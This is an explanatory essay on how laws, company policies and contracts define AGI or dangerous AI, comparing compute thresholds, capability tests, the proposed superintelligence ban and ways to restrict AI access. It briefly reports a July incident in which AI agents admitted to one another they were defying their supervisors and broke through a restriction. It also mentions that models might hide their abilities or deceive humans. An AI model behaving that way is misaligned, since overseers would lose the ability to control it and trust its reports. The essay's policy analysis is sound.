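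Stricter duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents, apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These models have high-impact capabilities, defined in the Act as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Because this definition compares a model with other models and not with people, a model could in principle leave this group when its rivals improved, even if it remained as dangerous as before. In practice, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which would take ten thousand chips about twelve days if each performed 10^15 operations a second. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below this threshold.

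California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on computing power and revenue. SB 53 includes dangerous abilities, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, among the risks that covered developers must address, but these abilities don't determine which models it covers.

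Computing power is only a proxy for danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. A rule based on computing power can therefore take effect before the system exists, which no test of abilities can do. However, a fixed threshold goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as Genewein and colleagues report, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 10^25 in just over two years. Revenue is a proxy for whether a company can afford to comply, but it has little to do with danger, since a small company's model can help a terrorist as much as a large one's.

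A model trained only on biology could exceed the computing thresholds in both SB 53 and the European law and still fall outside both laws. SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output", and the European definition also requires generality.

### Particular dangerous abilities

Company policies depend much less on breadth. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at the High level and while developing one at the Critical level.

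These triggers come closest to the explanation measure when they distinguish known threats from new ones. The broad performer could help with a known threat by applying published biology, whereas a new threat might need a theory from a system like the narrow theorist. But even the Critical level doesn't require an explanation, because a model could find a new threat by generating millions of variations on a virus and predicting which would spread, without any idea why.

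OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also watch for automated AI research. The broad performer could meet this threshold by recombining known techniques, so the threshold doesn't test for creativity either. It is also hard to tell when a company has reached it. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling in the pace of progress, but METR's estimates for the company range from below that figure to above it, so they don't establish whether progress has doubled. Anthropic and METR also use slightly different baselines.

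The companies write these thresholds themselves and decide when their models have reached them. Aguilera Briones compared the arrangements in June 2026. At OpenAI, senior leaders made the final decision with advice from an internal safety group, and the company published its reasons for changing the rules. Anthropic also made its own decisions, but it published risk reports and a log of changes, and said it hoped to get independent external review.

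### The proposed ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill combines every kind of trigger described so far. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department had set rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, set its threshold for advanced AI at 10^26 operations, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket.

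A small change in how a law defines breadth can change which systems it covers. An early summary of Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposed to outlaw systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill as introduced, Stan reports, covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The broad performer works at the level of a competent professional, so the early wording would have covered it. The later wording might not cover it if the comparison is with professionals, but would if the comparison is with the average adult, who can't draft a contract or write much software.

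The bill also defines superintelligence as the ability to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition describes the danger directly, but nobody could safely test for it. The bill therefore also bans systems with "precursor" characteristics, which are those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of these characteristics, that having any one is enough for a system to be banned, and that the ban covers possessing or funding such a system as well as deploying it. The six include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons,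 deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

Reason objects that this would outlaw systems people already use because of what later ones might do. The sponsors' press release supports the claim that current systems would be banned, since it describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research into smarter AI. The point about later systems is weaker, because current agents have already done some harm. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the July attack, in which agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

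The list is still very broad. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and only the vague condition that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence would seem to exclude it. "Automate" is unclear too. At Google, AI writes most of the production code, but people still guide or contribute to most changes, and lawyers could dispute whether that is automation. Developers would need to know whether the rules covered their systems, because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, the penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

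### A definition worth money

OpenAI and Microsoft have had a contract that depended on the word AGI. Aguilera Briones describes three versions of it. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI itself would first decide whether it had achieved AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and to offer OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI was achieved. OpenAI would still declare when that had happened, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it.

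In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the remaining payments no longer depended on any technological milestone. The companies didn't explain why, or say whether the panel still had a role. So when OpenAI's president said in September that "we're there", the remark mattered much less commercially than a formal declaration would have a year earlier.

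The earlier versions gave OpenAI a reason to conclude that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it. An expert panel could reduce that conflict but not remove it, since the experts would still have to choose a measure. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was little more than halfway to AGI in 2025, but someone who required only expert performance on many separate tasks might have concluded that it was AGI.

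A safety law that used the same word would create the opposite incentive. If reaching AGI brought new restrictions, a company would have a reason to say it hadn't reached it. Aguilera Briones observes that a company can benefit from claiming progress to investors and denying it to regulators. Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate their definition, but people affected by a private threshold have no part in those negotiations, and neither do governments that adopt a definition written elsewhere.

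### Five systems

The measures differ most clearly when applied to particular systems. The table includes the two imagined systems, the biology model that can design a dangerous virus but can't write a letter, a leading agent of December 2026, and a scientific model without aims, such as LawZero's proposed Scientist AI. For the first two measures, "yes" means a high result would call for special precautions. The last column shows what follows from testing for particular dangerous abilities, as the companies do.

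| System | Task performance | Learning efficiency | Creation of explanations | Dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad performer | Yes: test before release and limit access | Unknown, since it depends on past training | A tool, needing ordinary engineering precautions | Yes, if it can hack or automate AI research |
| Narrow theorist | No | Not across a wide range of tasks | For Deutsch, a person with rights if it truly explains; for Thomas, intelligent but not an AGI | Yes, if its theories could help someone make a weapon |
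| Biology model | No | No: its skill comes from training data | A tool, whose user is responsible for misuse | Yes: secure the model and screen its users |
| Frontier agent | Yes: test before release and limit access | Yes: retest as it learns | Disputed: it has created some explanations, but its limits are unknown | Yes: contain it, monitor it and restrict its hacking |
| Scientist AI | Partly: it answers questions in many fields but does few jobs | Unknown, since nobody has measured it | Disputed: an AGI for Thomas if its explanations have no limit; Deutsch doubts it could work without aims | Yes for weapons advice, less for acting by itself |

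Each column of the table places a different set of systems under safety rules. Tests of dangerous abilities cover the most systems, but only because the table assumes that examiners know which abilities to look for.

Examiners would need to retest models that learn quickly while people are using them, a precaution that is easy to overlook under measures other than learning efficiency. Examiners usually test a model before its release, and the results will stay accurate for a while if it learns slowly. But a model that learns quickly might pick up a dangerous skill from a user's documents a month later.

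Deutsch's all-or-nothing view doesn't allow for graduated precautions, because under it a system is treated as a machine until it becomes a person, and then as a citizen. Thomas's distinction leaves more room for them, since a narrow theorist could be intelligent enough to need watching without being an AGI.

### Who pays for mistakes

Any trigger will sometimes miss a dangerous system or restrain a harmless one. A trigger based on task performance would miss the biology model and the narrow theorist, and the people who caught the disease would bear the harm. It would also restrain the hospital's broad performer, which had no network connection and answered one doctor's questions. The developer would have to pay for the tests, and patients would wait longer for help.

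Safety rules triggered by learning efficiency would not cover a program that had practised on millions of security flaws and broke into networks by recognising familiar ones. The program learns very slowly, but it may already know enough to rob a bank. The same rules would restrict a toy robot that learned new board games remarkably quickly.

The companies' tests of dangerous abilities are better targeted, but they can only find abilities that someone thought to test for. A model that understands its situation might also hide what it can do. A model that helps design vaccines needs much of the same knowledge as one that helps evade them, so the threshold meant to stop terrorists also hinders vaccine researchers and delays vaccines for the people who would receive them.

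How many of these mistakes are acceptable depends on what the trigger sets off. Suppose that a safety review costs $2 million and would reliably prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. The review is worth its cost whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent, so a regulator should be willing to review hundreds of harmless systems to catch one dangerous one. Now suppose that the trigger leads to a ban, which destroys $500 million worth of benefits. The ban is worth its cost only if the chance of disaster is above 50 per cent. (If the disaster would be far worse than $1 billion, both percentages are much lower.)

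The AI Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act both use 10^25 operations as a threshold, but crossing it leads to testing and reporting under the first and a halt under the second. An imprecise proxy is much easier to justify as a trigger for testing and reporting than for a halt. For the same reason, broad precursor traits are a reasonable basis for inspecting a system but a poor one for imprisoning its developers.

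### A person treated as a tool, or a tool as a person

With the explanation measure, a mistake can also wrong the system itself. If an examiner wrongly classifies an AGI as a tool, its owner may lock it in a computer, alter its goals or delete it. These are sensible precautions with a tool, but if Deutsch is right about what makes someone a person, the AGI would be imprisoned, forcibly indoctrinated or killed. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the new federal agency would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If such a system could create explanations, Deutsch would presumably regard destroying it as execution without a trial.

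This mistake would mainly harm the system, which, unlike a company or a patient, couldn't sue or vote. It might also harm other people if the system rebelled, as Deutsch predicts. No performance test could prevent the mistake, because a system's score on bookkeeping or hacking doesn't show whether it is a person by his standard.

The opposite mistake would harm humans. If a court wrongly recognised a banking program as a person, engineers might need its consent to correct a fault, and its developer could argue that the program should be liable for the money it lost. Companies would have a strong incentive to encourage this mistake whenever it reduced their own liability.

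People who are unsure whether a system is a tool or a person can at least choose steps they can reverse. A developer that retires a model can keep a copy instead of deleting it, which is a small burden if the model was a tool but could matter enormously if it was a person. A court could forbid gratuitous mistreatment of a system without giving it property or a vote. Neither step fully satisfies Deutsch, who wants equal rights for every AGI. Restricting a system's internet access is harder to defend as a compromise, because it may be both the most useful safety precaution and the one a person would most resent.

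### Is a definition fit for public use?

Aguilera Briones proposed a framework in June 2026 to help governments judge definitions of AGI before relying on them. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five points. Competent people should be able to agree on whether a system has passed. The definition should require breadth that a company can't redefine after seeing its results. It should state what role autonomy plays, since otherwise a judge can't tell whether answering a user's prompts is enough. It should specify the standard of comparison, such as which humans the system is compared with, and keep the same meaning over time.

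Aguilera Briones applied these criteria to one representative of each of five approaches:

| Definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
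| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

There is no total score, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is supposed to reveal. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule. Its findings don't affect the ratings. The audit applies to governments too, since a ministry may be no more accountable than a company.

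Deutsch's definition isn't among the five, but his statements suggest it would rate low for testability, because he denies that there is any fixed, testable criterion for an AGI's output. It would rate high for breadth. He is clear that an AGI chooses its own aims, but a judge would struggle to verify that it had done so. Thomas's creation rate might earn a partial rating for testability if examiners could agree on how severe each test was. A low rating wouldn't prove Deutsch wrong, since Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition can describe intelligence correctly and still be a bad public standard.

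The framework is more useful for exposing hidden choices than for making them, because it gives the same ratings to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and Chollet's, which measure different things. On the evidence from 2024 and 2025, neither definition supported the claim that AGI had arrived. Models have since nearly solved the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so supporters of the two definitions might now disagree about whether an agent is AGI, and the ratings would offer no way to choose between the definitions.

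The ratings are also one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that no independent group has checked whether others would give the same ones. Aguilera Briones also has a personal interest in the framework, because it supports their wider research on how countries can govern imported technology. One example is Latin America, where the nineteen countries in a regional index produce about 6.6 per cent of world output but receive about 1.12 per cent of global AI investment. Few of them can expect to write the definitions that the leading companies use, but with some expertise they could challenge a definition before adopting it.

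The main limitation for safety rules, which Aguilera Briones acknowledges, is that the framework is meant to settle whether a system is AGI. A rule meant to trigger protection early can sensibly accept more false alarms, just as most people would want a smoke detector even if burnt toast sets it off. The ratings therefore shouldn't decide which safety trigger to use. The audit is easier to apply to safety rules, because it matters who is allowed to switch off a trigger regardless of what activates it.

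### Rules that don't mention AGI

Lawmakers could avoid much of this dispute by leaving AGI out of their rules, as the AI Act and SB 53 do. Aguilera Briones agrees that research on dangerous behaviour can proceed without a definition of AGI, and that one is necessary only where a contract, regulation or public claim depends on the term. A hospital doesn't need to know whether a system is an AGI to require a doctor's approval before the system changes a prescription.

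Luuk goes further and argues that rules should concentrate on what a system can do and know instead of how intelligent it is. He expresses a system's competence as

IKC + KC + C

where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the system can take with its permissions and tools. Each runs from 0 to 1. The first term represents what a system achieves by discovering things, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what access alone allows. The hospital's broad performer has plenty of knowledge but very little control, so its total is low. Connecting it to the bank account raises all three terms.

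The formula's structure almost guarantees that restricting control will look more effective than restricting intelligence. It can be rewritten as C × (1 + K + IK), so halving a system's control always halves its competence, while removing all its intelligence lowers competence by at most a third. Luuk presents the formula as a schematic model, and nobody has measured these quantities in real systems.

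His simulations provide some separate support. In one, an agent working at digital speed had to wait for authorisation at ten points. Without those delays, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but with them it was only 2.8 times as fast. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission took up most of its time. A regulator could similarly require human approval for large payments or new network connections, without deciding whether the system creates explanations.

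However, the simulated agents couldn't forge an authorisation, whereas the July agents did break through a restriction. Luuk counts such a breach as a gain in control, but a system's chance of achieving one depends partly on its intelligence. Rules about access therefore still need to be accompanied by tests of the abilities a system could use to get around them.

A safety rule that lists only particular dangerous abilities will miss any that nobody has imagined, and a system that creates new explanations is especially likely to develop such an ability. A rule can still use general scores and learning speed as an early warning without calling the system an AGI.

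A law could effectively regulate AI systems' access to laboratories, computers and bank accounts and still allow a company to own a system that is a person, because the law wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the system has rights. To decide that, Deutsch would want lawmakers to ask whether the system creates explanations, while people who base moral status on suffering would want them to ask whether it can feel.
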